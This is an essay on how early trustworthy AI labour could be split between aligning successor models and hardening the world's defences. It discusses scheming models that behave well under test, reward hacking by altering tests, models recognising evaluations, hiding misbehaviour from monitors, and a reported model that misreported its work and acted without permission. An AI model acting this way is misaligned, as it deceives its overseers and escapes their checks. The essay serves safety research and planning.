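# Aligning the next AI generation first or hardening the world first: two ways to spend early trustworthy AI

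## What the two orderings are

The first AI systems able to do much of the research that AI safety needs may arrive some time before systems that could cause a catastrophe, and researchers have proposed quite different uses for the interval. Suppose a developer can run a hundred thousand copies of its newest model at once, and each does research about as well as the developer's best staff. The staff have decent evidence that the copies do what people ask of them, and they expect perhaps a year to pass before they or a rival build something far more capable. The copies could spend that year finding ways to make the next model trustworthy and to tell whether it is. Or they could leave the next model mostly alone and look for flaws in power-grid software before attackers do, design detectors and vaccines for new pathogens, and help governments agree on rules. Without a deliberate decision, most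 of the labour would probably go into making the next model more capable as quickly as possible, because commercial pressure favours that over either option.

In the *alignment-first* ordering, most of the labour goes into making the next model trustworthy, while in the *hardening-first* ordering, most of it goes into the outside world's defences and institutions.

### Terms

The model in the example is *early trustworthy AI*, meaning AI that can do much of the research and engineering that safety requires, whose work people have good reason to rely on, and that could not yet easily overpower them. The last condition matters because a model that could overpower its developers would already be the danger that the year's work is meant to prevent. Its *successor* is the next, more capable generation of AI, which the current model partly or wholly builds. *The window* is the time between the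 arrival of early trustworthy AI and the arrival of successors that could cause a catastrophe.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes *alignment* as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment means it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new, even when it believes nobody is supervising. Goal alignment may be enough for a model if a person checks all its results, but it is unlikely to be enough for a successor, because people won't be able to check most of what the successor does.

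An AI can be untrustworthy in at least two ways. It may be *scheming*, which means behaving well so that it can later pursue goals its developers did not intend. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence that it can be trusted. Or it may have no hidden goals but still produce *slop*, which is work that looks sound on a quick review but isn't. Either fault would ruin a vaccine design or an alignment result.

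*Handoff* means letting AIs do work or make decisions without people checking them. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny call this deference in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Handoff comes in degrees. For example, a company might stop checking the code its AI writes but still check the AI's strategic decisions. In full deference, AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions, and people have no control left that would still work if the AIs turned out to be badly misaligned.

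*Exogenous risk* is danger from outside the project that holds the trustworthy AI, such as rival developers, misuse, stolen models or war. A project's *lead time* is how far it is ahead of the next project that could build equally dangerous AI. This lead limits how long the project can work before some of these outside dangers arrive.

### The two orderings

Under alignment-first, the copies design training methods for the successor, look for hidden faults in it and build the case for or against trusting it. Broad work on defence waits, because supporters expect an aligned successor to do it faster and better. They worry most about a misaligned successor, because a sufficiently capable one could get around whatever defences people had put up. They hope that trust can pass down a chain of generations. Greenblatt and Stastny call a good enough starting point for such a chain a "Basin of Good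 Deference".

Hardening-first assumes that somebody's alignment work will fail. Even if a company aligns its own successor perfectly, a careless rival may still build a misaligned one, or a thief may steal a copy and remove its safeguards. So the copies spend the year on *hardening*, which means making the world harder to attack, quicker to recover and better able to make decisions, whatever AI comes next. They leave the deepest alignment research for later, and ideally the company delays the successor too. Supporters most fear a world with nothing to stop a single laboratory's failure or limit the damage.

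Each ordering therefore depends on an assumption that looks unsafe and that supporters of the other ordering doubt. Alignment-first works only if the careful project stays far enough ahead that its own successor is the one that matters most. Hardening-first depends on defences that still work against the following year's attackers, including AI attackers.

### Order, share and authority

People debating whether alignment or defence should come "first" tend to conflate the order of the work, the share of labour each gets, and who decides.

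The two orderings leave less choice about what comes first than their names suggest. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra called aligning the AIs doing the work, and their successors, "the foundation of everything else". Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Under either ordering, people have to do some checking of the AIs they have before putting them to serious use. Some hardening has to start even earlier. Cotra's example is stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, which takes a long time and which AIs may do little to help with when they first become dangerous.

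A company can schedule alignment first and still give it very little of its AI labour. Cotra suspects that the companies' plans are most likely to fail in something like this way, with a company that has the equivalent of 100,000 very able people putting perhaps 100 of them on safety. The split between alignment and hardening would then hardly matter, since almost all the labour would go into capability. Comparing the two orderings is only useful if somebody has already diverted a substantial share of AI labour from capability work.

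People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Full deference would pass those decisions to the AIs, including how to divide effort between alignment, capability and outside dangers, so a company that hands off early in effect lets its AIs choose the ordering. Organisations outside the company could also affect the ordering. Cotra imagines a foundation that spends billions of dollars on AI labour for protective work in the critical months, if the developers will sell it. A company could then work mainly on alignment while a foundation or a government paid for biodefence, and the world would follow a mix of the two orderings that nobody had chosen.

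### Where the ideas came from

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, made the case for alignment-first in 2022. He argued that people might be unable to solve alignment fully, but could aim to build a system just aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet either. People would only have to recognise good ideas, which Leike thought was often easier than producing them.

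That last step matters a great deal, because if people cannot tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, a million proposals are no more useful than ten. Leike answered that the same inability would also stop people from adopting proposals written by other people. This is true, but it doesn't make the automated version safe. He himself raised the further difficulty that much of the daily work in alignment research resembles machine-learning research in general, so a system good at alignment research may speed up machine-learning research even more. He expected machine-learning research to be automated in any case.

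OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme a year later. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team, with a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Many copies would then align a more capable system, and so on upwards. The plan for the first such researcher had three steps:

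- develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge, with AIs helping to evaluate other AIs;
- validate the result, by automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the model;
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the tests catch them.

The team gave itself four years. The announcement is now mainly of historical interest, but alignment-first still follows the plan it outlined, which is to build a first trustworthy AI researcher and then a chain of successors.

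Hardening-first comes from more scattered sources. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" as a long reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technology but favouring the kinds that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He restated the idea in *d/acc* (2025), with four fields of defence (physical, biological, cyber and information). One of his aims was technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

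Buterin's proposal is a precursor of hardening-first, but it was not a plan for using the labour of a trustworthy AI, and he preferred AI as a tool to AI as an autonomous worker. Readers in the AI safety community raised the objection he found most compelling. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody must also slow down the dangerous work. Buterin largely accepted the point. His second essay adds legal liability and, as a stronger measure, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two. A large supply of AI labour might answer the objection differently, by doing decades of defensive work in the time available. Hardening-first depends on this being possible, which is still an open question.

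Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues gave the defensive idea a stricter form in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. In their running example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a firm's staff into giving away access. The firm can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people reach sensitive files (defence). It can keep false documents on its servers so that stolen material is worth less to a buyer (remedy).

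The argument for adaptation is based on the growing number of AI developers. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, researchers had counted 29 organisations that had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Rules and safeguards that act on developers weaken as that number rises, because some developers will skip the safeguards and some users will remove them. The same reasoning counts against relying on one well-aligned successor.

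Hardening is also broader than adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it. They would not count a treaty that slows the training of new models as adaptation, because it changes which capabilities exist, but it is still hardening because it is an example of the world making better decisions. By February 2026 the general idea had reached the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which treats resilience as an extra layer on top of technical safeguards. The report describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, so a plan that relies mostly on them would start from a weak position.

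### Hardly anyone holds either ordering pure

Cotra's list of uses for early AI labour includes items from both orderings. The first is aligning the present AIs and every generation they help to build. The second is cyber defence, where AIs that are good at finding flaws in weapons systems and power grids should find and patch them before hostile users do. For biodefence, she wants faster detection of new pathogens, faster medical countermeasures, and far more manufacturing of protective equipment. Her most speculative item is using AI to improve collective decisions by helping people find the truth together and reach compromises that many of them like.

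Wiblin suggested to Cotra that alignment might be the worst item on such a list, because asking an AI of doubtful loyalty to align itself sounds more self-defeating than asking it for a vaccine. Cotra disagreed. An AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do bad work on biodefence, and an AI with something to hide would have a reason to spoil any tool that helped people think more clearly. Her reply seems right about scheming, and it removes one argument for hardening first, that defence can make do with a less trustworthy AI. It doesn't settle how easily people can catch bad work on each task.

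Cotra expects early AIs to be strongest at work that resembles machine learning and software engineering, which includes much of safety research, and weaker at policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy. This favours using early AI labour for alignment and cyber defence, whichever ordering one prefers. She adds that AIs good at AI research could put some of their effort into improving their own weaker skills.

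Redwood Research's essay also requires the same AIs to align their successors, deal with exogenous risks as they arise, and buy more time, for instance by negotiating with rivals or promoting better policy. Greenblatt and Stastny care a great deal about keeping each successive generation of AIs trustworthy, but on their account a project may still fail because an outside danger arrives too soon.

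Cotra also told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to make AI safe, though none had said what fraction of the AI's labour would go to this. OpenAI's current documents confirm that it plans to use AI this way. The company believes it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects automated research to help both to solve alignment and to build defences against increasingly capable AI. Pachocki says OpenAI would iterate on alignment with its automated researcher and make defence a primary focus of deployment.

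Google DeepMind fits her description less well. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still refer readers to their 2025 paper for the team's overall vision. The Decoder, a news site, reported that DeepMind contrasts its approach with OpenAI's, treating automation as a supporting tool that can speed up alignment research while emphasizing robust training, monitoring and security. Still, the entry *Google Deepmind* in an independent survey of AI safety groups lists automated alignment research among the work of the company's safety teams. Cotra based her claim about Anthropic on her general reading of the company's public communications, so it is only as firm as that reading.

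In his essay, Pachocki says the strongest reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, although he warns against letting that need excuse recklessness. Cotra argues more mildly that it may be worth pushing capabilities a little further if the result is an AI much better at biodefence and still controllable. If they are right, the choice between the orderings is less clear, because hardening itself requires more capable AI, and each step towards it uses up some of the window.

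## How much AI labour the window holds

Four numbers roughly limit how much early trustworthy AI can do, whether alignment or hardening comes first: how many AI workers run at once, how much each gets done compared with a person, what share of them work on safety, and how many years the window lasts. Their product is the number of person-years that alignment and hardening have to share.

The company in Cotra's example, with its 100,000 human equivalents, gets 50,000 person-years of work out of a six-month window. If only 100 of them do safety research, as she fears, they do 50 person-years of it. Doubling the window would raise that to 100 person-years. Assigning 5% of the workers to safety would raise it to 2,500 within the original six months.

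Labour spent on capability also shortens the window. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that once AI has automated AI research, progress that would otherwise have taken ten years might take a year or two, or even six months. A developer that moves workers from capability to safety therefore slows its own approach to dangerous systems, although its rivals may not slow down.

Even the number of AI workers is hard to estimate. Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. One agent can't be counted as one human worker, because a person may still have to set the task, correct mistakes and check the result.

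### A window that people can use

Cotra thinks the plan can work only if the window lasts at least six months to a year, people can recognise it as it approaches, and the AIs are good at more than AI research.

The window might be much shorter than that. If an AI went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks of crossing some threshold, people would have no time to redirect its work, and they probably wouldn't notice the change until it was too late. Rivals can also shorten the window. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). An American company that stopped to do safety work might therefore have only a few months before a domestic rival caught up, unless the rival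 slowed down too.

Some researchers think even a year would be far too short. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe people are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. Cotra is more hopeful about AI labour but also says twelve months is not enough. She would extend the period to ten years or more if governments and companies could agree to it.

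People might also fail to notice the window. Companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, so a company that kept its best systems for internal use could be far ahead of what outsiders see. Test scores also stop being informative once models approach full marks. Cotra would rather have companies report their best internal scores every three months, along with the fraction of code changes that AIs mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. She considers faster discovery inside the company the clearest sign, but a late one. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

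Noticing that the window has opened only helps if someone acts on it. Wiblin imagined the head of a foundation putting off a decision for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm, and a company still debating its plans when the window closed. Cotra agreed that large companies are bad at changing direction suddenly. She hopes they will steadily raise the share of AI labour they spend on safety as their AIs improve, so that the final increase isn't so large.

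### Where AI labour is strongest

The AIs might also have the wrong skills. Cotra describes a bad case in which they are brilliant at AI research and useless for anything else, including safety research. Perhaps all they can do is help the next model learn from fewer examples. Wiblin objected that an AI this narrow isn't very dangerous. Cotra replied that the danger would come at the end, if the narrow AIs came across a training method that produced a general and rapidly improving system. The company would have known for months that time was short but had no AI that could do protective work.

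A milder version of this is already visible. When Cotra spoke to Wiblin in 2025, AIs were much more helpful to her friends in machine-learning research than to her, since her work consisted of grant decisions, emails and what she called "weird thinking". She attributes the difference to how quickly a trainer can recognise success. A trainer can check whether a program runs and reward the AI accordingly, millions of times. Policy papers are also easy to reward, but the reward goes to those that look good to a reader. Training an AI to run a year-long project with thousands of people and robots is much harder because the result comes late.

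Because of this unevenness, AI labour will help with some tasks more than others within each ordering. Finding and patching software flaws is hardening work that gives quick results, whereas alignment work such as assessing an argument for trusting a successor has no quick test. Commercial incentives will probably widen the gap. Coding and AI research bring in money and are fairly easy to train for, so companies have less reason to improve their AIs' judgement on hard conceptual questions.

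Cotra advises people to start now on whatever AIs will be worst at when the window opens. This includes building physical stockpiles and getting people used to political ideas. Officials might need years to get used to the idea of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down before they would think of asking an AI to draft one. Governments also adopt AI more slowly than companies do, and she worries that regulators with outdated tools will be trying to oversee a much faster industry.

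### Steps that more workers cannot shorten

A person-year is a misleading unit when one step has to wait for another. Cotra gives the example of a theoretical problem that takes several insights to solve, each of which is hard to think of without the one before. A hundred AIs can search for the first insight in parallel, then for the second once one of them has found the first. If there are four insights and each takes a month to test, the solution takes at least four months, even with a million AIs.

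The usual way to express this limit is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job speeds up by a factor *n* and the rest doesn't, the whole job speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). If people have to do a tenth of the work themselves, the job can never go more than ten times faster, however fast the AIs become. Anthropic has run into this limit. As Claude, its AI model, produced more code, human review of that code became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

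When each insight depends on the last, AIs that think faster can shorten the work, but extra copies running at the same speed help much less. Neither does much to speed up building a factory that takes months to complete, or negotiations that require officials from two countries to meet in person. Hardening involves more such steps than alignment does, so the same number of AI person-years may achieve less in hardening, even if the AIs are equally skilled at both.

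Researchers disagree about how much AI labour speeds up AI research, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated earlier that doubling its overall progress would take a staff productivity uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that overall progress would double if AI made staff work about five times faster. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times. If progress grows as a fixed power of labour speed, the guess of five implies that staff working four times faster would make progress about 1.8 times faster. These estimates are about capability research, and safety research could respond differently.

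### When the work exceeds the lead

One model based on Greenblatt's arguments for early handoff estimates how much work a well-meaning company with a lead of one to twelve months would need to do. In its central case, a reckless rival is three months from building AIs that rapidly improve their own software. To deal with that, the company has to build extremely powerful AIs, and doing so safely requires breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agents and philosophy. At the ordinary pace of research, these might take 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times the three months available.

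In the model, the necessary speed comes from three factors. AIs think perhaps 50 times faster than people. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 speeds the work up by only another 10 to 20 times, because of the limits on parallel work. Working around the clock adds a factor of three. Together these make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times faster, which is more than enough. Without the faster thinking, though, the AIs would get through only 7.5 to 15 years of work in three months, which is less than even the low estimate of what the plan needs. So the plan depends heavily on whether the work is mostly thinking or mostly waiting for experiments.

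The company has three levers:

- **Training time.** It can spend more of its lead on training larger models. They will be more capable, but they may also be more likely to scheme and better at hiding it, and less time will remain for everything else.
- **Evaluation or deployment.** It can divide the remaining time between testing the AIs for scheming and putting them to work. More testing makes a handoff to schemers less likely, but it leaves the AIs less time to deal with outside dangers.
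- **Oversight.** It can have people and weaker, trusted AIs check more of the work. This protects against scheming, but the AIs then have to keep waiting for the checkers.

The conflict is sharpest over oversight. Checking conceptual work properly means reading it, learning the new ideas and developing a feel for them, which is nearly as hard as doing the work. Even if AIs helped with the checking, the model allows a speed-up of perhaps ten times, or two and a half years of work in three months. On this model, the company should hand off early and to relatively weak AIs, provided they reason about conceptual questions as well as good human researchers. If the company tests for too long, its AIs can no longer finish in time, so it has to train larger ones, which uses up still more of its lead.

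Almost every number in this argument is a guess, and the model comes with a long list of weaknesses:

- The company may simply race instead of using its lead for safety.
- A thief might steal the AI and cut the lead short.
- Larger models might turn out to scheme less, which would weaken the case for handing off to small ones.
- Company leaders or a government could use AIs with better strategic judgement to seize power, and oversight wouldn't help if the same people controlled it.
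- The model treats a handoff to schemers after one month as no worse than one after six, although in the extra five months governments might act or the rival might stumble.

The last of these seems especially serious. Early handoff makes sense if disaster is otherwise nearly certain, but much less sense if waiting leaves a fair chance that the outside danger will recede. The guess of 25 to 125 years matters even more, because if five years of conceptual work were enough, the company would need to go only 20 times faster and could keep many more of its checks.

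### How far AI has sped up AI research

The closest outside look at the actual pace of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview its staff. According to AP (2026), they concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential material from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

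Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He said METR also found that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, and that progress could speed up further by default.

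Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, based on the public version of METR's report, which she did not work on. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would put the window near the short end of the range she considers workable, and part of it may already have passed.

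Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude performs. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. It did at least large chunks of more than 90% of the work, including that 26%. No part the company measured was fully autonomous, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

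The speed-up from Claude's share of the work depends on how fast the rest gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. Doubling the speed would also require the other 74% to go about one and a half times faster, whether through Claude's help or for another reason, such as more computing power. Present-day AI research is therefore somewhere between assisted and automated, and people are still a large part of what limits its speed. They would limit AI safety work in the same way, unless the company stopped checking that work.

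### Promised and delivered shares

A company has more control over the share that goes to safety than over the other three numbers in the budget. The best-known promise is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept this promise. They said the leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

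The promise was also vague. Quartz noted that, according to one source, OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI later described it as a commitment to AI safety in general, so other teams' work might count towards it. A fifth of the computing power secured by 2023 is also a fixed amount, whereas the company's total kept growing. If the total doubled every year, a yearly allocation equal to 5% of it at the start would be little more than half a per cent of it by the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise while giving safety a tiny share of its computing power by the time the window opened.

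Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research that AIs carried out took about 12% in the same week. One week may not be typical, and the 6% includes safety experiments that people ran, so the share of AI labour that goes to safety could be higher or lower. Anthropic made no promise about future shares when it published these figures.

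The table applies these shares to Cotra's 100,000 workers, treating a share of computing power as if it were a share of labour.

| Share for safety | Workers on safety | Person-years in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the outcome Cotra fears) | 100 | 50 |
| 1–2% (reported for the Superalignment team) | 1,000–2,000 | 500–1,000 |
| 6% (Anthropic, one week in July 2026) | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% (OpenAI's pledge, on the generous reading) | 20,000 | 10,000 |

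OpenAI's newer 20% figure is easy to confuse with its old pledge. Its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI says detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This may well make the AIs safer to use, but the extra spending produces no safety research.

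In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports. Both steps help, but neither commits the company to spending any share of its AI labour on safety later, when the pressure to race may be much stronger.

A binding share would require someone to decide what counts as safety research, which Cotra thinks only very technical regulators could do. The change would also have to be large to make much difference. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a company spends 66% of its computing power on capability research without an agreement. With one, 20% goes to capability research and 51% to customers.

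Computing power for safety research could also come from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking computing power from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety work more time, while taking it from customers leaves those dates unchanged. In the model's main case, shifting computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Of the rules Gan tested, the best one that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, a rate nobody has measured.

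Taking computing power from customers could slow hardening, because some of those customers may be doing the hardening. A foundation that wants AI labour for biodefence has to buy it. Cotra thinks the leading company might keep its best models to itself, or might charge more than the foundation can pay because the same chips could be training the next model. She suggests that foundations own chips or shares in chip makers, so that their wealth rises with the price of computing. She expects the best models to be on sale at the start of the window, while competition is close, but she is much less sure about later. If each advance speeds up the next, a small lead can grow into a large one, and the leader then has less need to sell.

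## How alignment could pass from one generation to the next

The alignment-first strategy relies on each AI generation aligning the next. The first trustworthy AI only has to align a model slightly more capable than itself, not a superintelligence, and that model then does the same for its successor.

### One link in the chain

The work starts with training design. People give the trusted AI a description of how the successor should behave, a partly trained model and the results of earlier training runs. It returns a plan for which tasks the successor will practise on and how to score its attempts. Some of this is routine. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested having AI agents clean up training data and people review it by hand as well, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But the plan's quality depends on how much effort the AI puts into the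 parts that nobody can easily check. A scheming AI could write a plan that passes its own goals to the successor, and an honest but careless one could overlook a serious flaw.

During training, the successor attempts tasks and the trusted AI scores each attempt. These scores act as rewards that shape the successor's behaviour, so they have to reflect what people want, even where the successor is better at the task than its grader. Otherwise the successor may learn *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by altering the test its program must pass. OpenAI wants graders to penalise such tricks and wants to hide the successor's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the successor could learn to write it whatever it was doing, and people would lose a useful way to spot misbehaviour.

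Copies of the trusted AI then test the finished successor for dishonesty, sabotage and poor judgement, and report what they tried and found. The results are unreliable if the successor behaves differently when it notices a test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The tests also have to resemble the successor's future job, which could amount to years of human work. A developer could remove a recent year of safety research from the training data and see whether the successor makes the same discoveries. This would be a good test of how the successor handles long research projects, but it's so expensive that a company could probably run only a few.

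Judges, who may be people, AIs or a mixture, have to read all this evidence and decide whether to let the successor take over, train it again or stop. They must be able to spot a bad argument in a long technical file, and they need the authority to say no. Suppose AIs complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. That is 5,000 eight-hour working days of results every day. A research team that still approves every release at that point may no longer be checking them properly, even if it never decided to stop.

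If the judges approve, the successor receives the trusted AI's permissions and unfinished research, and begins planning the training of its own successor. It then has to stay trustworthy through far more work than anyone has tested. In Redwood Research's essay on deference, Greenblatt says that alignment must survive the equivalent of decades of research, including "memetic drift", in which ideas that spread among the copies change how they behave. He guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AIs to safely match top experts for about a month, and that extending that to a decade is easier.

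### The inductive argument

The argument for building a chain of such links works like a proof by induction. If the first AI is trustworthy, and if every trustworthy AI produces a trustworthy successor, then every AI in the chain is trustworthy. People have to establish only the first premise themselves, on a model still close enough to their own level for them to test. After that, each generation has to handle only a small increase in capability.

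Small increases help because trained behaviour usually carries over to similar tasks. If a successor behaves well in tests that closely resemble its new job but badly in the job itself, an outsider may have tampered with the training data or hijacked the model afterwards. If the developer can rule out both, the most likely remaining explanation is that the successor was only pretending to be aligned. Each generation's main task is then to make sure the next one isn't pretending, which is much narrower than predicting everything a far more capable system might do.

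A more modest version of the argument compares the AIs with the people they would replace. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve work they haven't read properly. Handing the work to AIs improves safety if the AIs are better than those people at every skill the job needs and at least as trustworthy. If AIs initially keep one another honest as well as people would, and the job includes preserving their ability to do so, they should continue to do it as well as people would have. This version depends on the AIs failing in different ways, because one persuasive philosophical argument might change the values of a million identical copies. The comparison also doesn't show how dangerous the work is in absolute terms, since it might go badly whether people or AIs supervise it.

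Anthropic describes the first alignment projects that AIs carry out autonomously as "load-bearing". It expects the later work to be much easier if the models doing these projects are well aligned. If the models are inclined to sabotage the projects, the company at best loses the use of its most capable tools, and at worst trusts them and doesn't notice the damage or can't undo it.

Critics reply that the chain still requires people to solve the core of the alignment problem. People would have to build an AI that makes its descendants robustly aligned, and whose descendants keep doing the same in situations nobody has foreseen. The critics argue that anyone who knew how to build such an AI would have little left to solve.

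They think people don't know how because ordinary training, like Leike's plan, depends on people recognising good answers. It rewards whatever the judges prefer. Suppose a panel of judges underrates some danger and rewards the essays it finds most convincing. A model trained on those rewards will learn to write reassuring essays, and a more capable model will write more convincing ones. A trusted AI that learned alignment research this way would pick up its judges' blind spots.

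Supporters answer that people can train an AI to imitate how good researchers change their minds over time, instead of rewarding it for repeating their current opinions. An AI that faithfully imitated an expert over three months of work could help build one that did so over six months, then a year. Critics object that several three-month stints may not add up to six months of thought, because some problems need one long, connected line of reasoning. A system made of safe parts also isn't always safe. And if a faithful imitation of a very able person can already reflect on its position and scheme, the plan fails before the first AI helps build a second.

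People also disagree about what a developer should do if a test catches a successor scheming. The developer could train the model until it passes, but the model may only have learned to hide its scheming from the test, and the developer can't easily tell whether it has. A safer course is to discard the model, change the training method and try again, using the test only to choose between methods. Machine-learning researchers likewise keep some data for testing only, because a model can't easily learn to beat a test it never trains on. Discarding models that fail puts less pressure on models to deceive than training them to pass, but a developer who keeps trying methods until a model passes could still end up with a schemer that the test misses.

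The critics seem right that induction doesn't remove the central difficulty. But it does make people's task easier, because a schemer of roughly human ability should be easier to catch than one far more capable than humans. Whether it's easy enough is an empirical question, and a developer may have only months to answer it.

### How errors build up along a chain

The number of handovers matters too, and so does the kind of error. The numbers in the two illustrations below are invented.

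Suppose each handover either succeeds or fails permanently, and that the risks are independent. If each succeeds 98% of the time, all ten in a row succeed 82% of the time (0.98^10). At 90% each, that falls to 35%. Real risks probably wouldn't be independent, since generations that share training methods and tests would also miss the same problems. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw determines whether all ten handovers succeed, so the whole chain succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%, and nearly all the danger comes at the first handover.

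Other errors are partial, and later generations might repair them. Let e(n) be the error of generation n, for example the fraction of important judgements on which it departs from what its overseers would want. Each generation passes on some multiple c of its own error, and a further amount d creeps in during training:

e(n+1) = c × e(n) + d

With c = 0.5, d = 0.02 and a starting error of 0.10, the next three generations have errors of 0.07, 0.055 and 0.0475. The error settles at d/(1 − c), which is 0.04, so later generations are better aligned than the first but never perfectly aligned. If c is 1.2 instead, the error rises to 0.14, then 0.188, and reaches about 0.40 after five generations. A perfect first AI would only delay this rise, since an error starting from zero would still pass 0.10 in the fourth generation.

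Nobody knows what c and d would be for AIs that align other AIs, but at least one recent model was less aligned than the one before it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. The new model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's tests caught both problems, and the company cancelled the release. The case shows that alignment can get worse from one model to the next even when the developer is trying to preserve it, though it wasn't a trial of AI aligning AI, because people were still directing the work.

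### The basin of good deference

The result of the equation depends on whether c is below 1, so that each generation passes on only part of its own error. Greenblatt and Stastny's "Basin of Good Deference" amounts to a hope that c is below 1 for any AI that starts out good enough. An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so, without it or them causing a catastrophe along the way.

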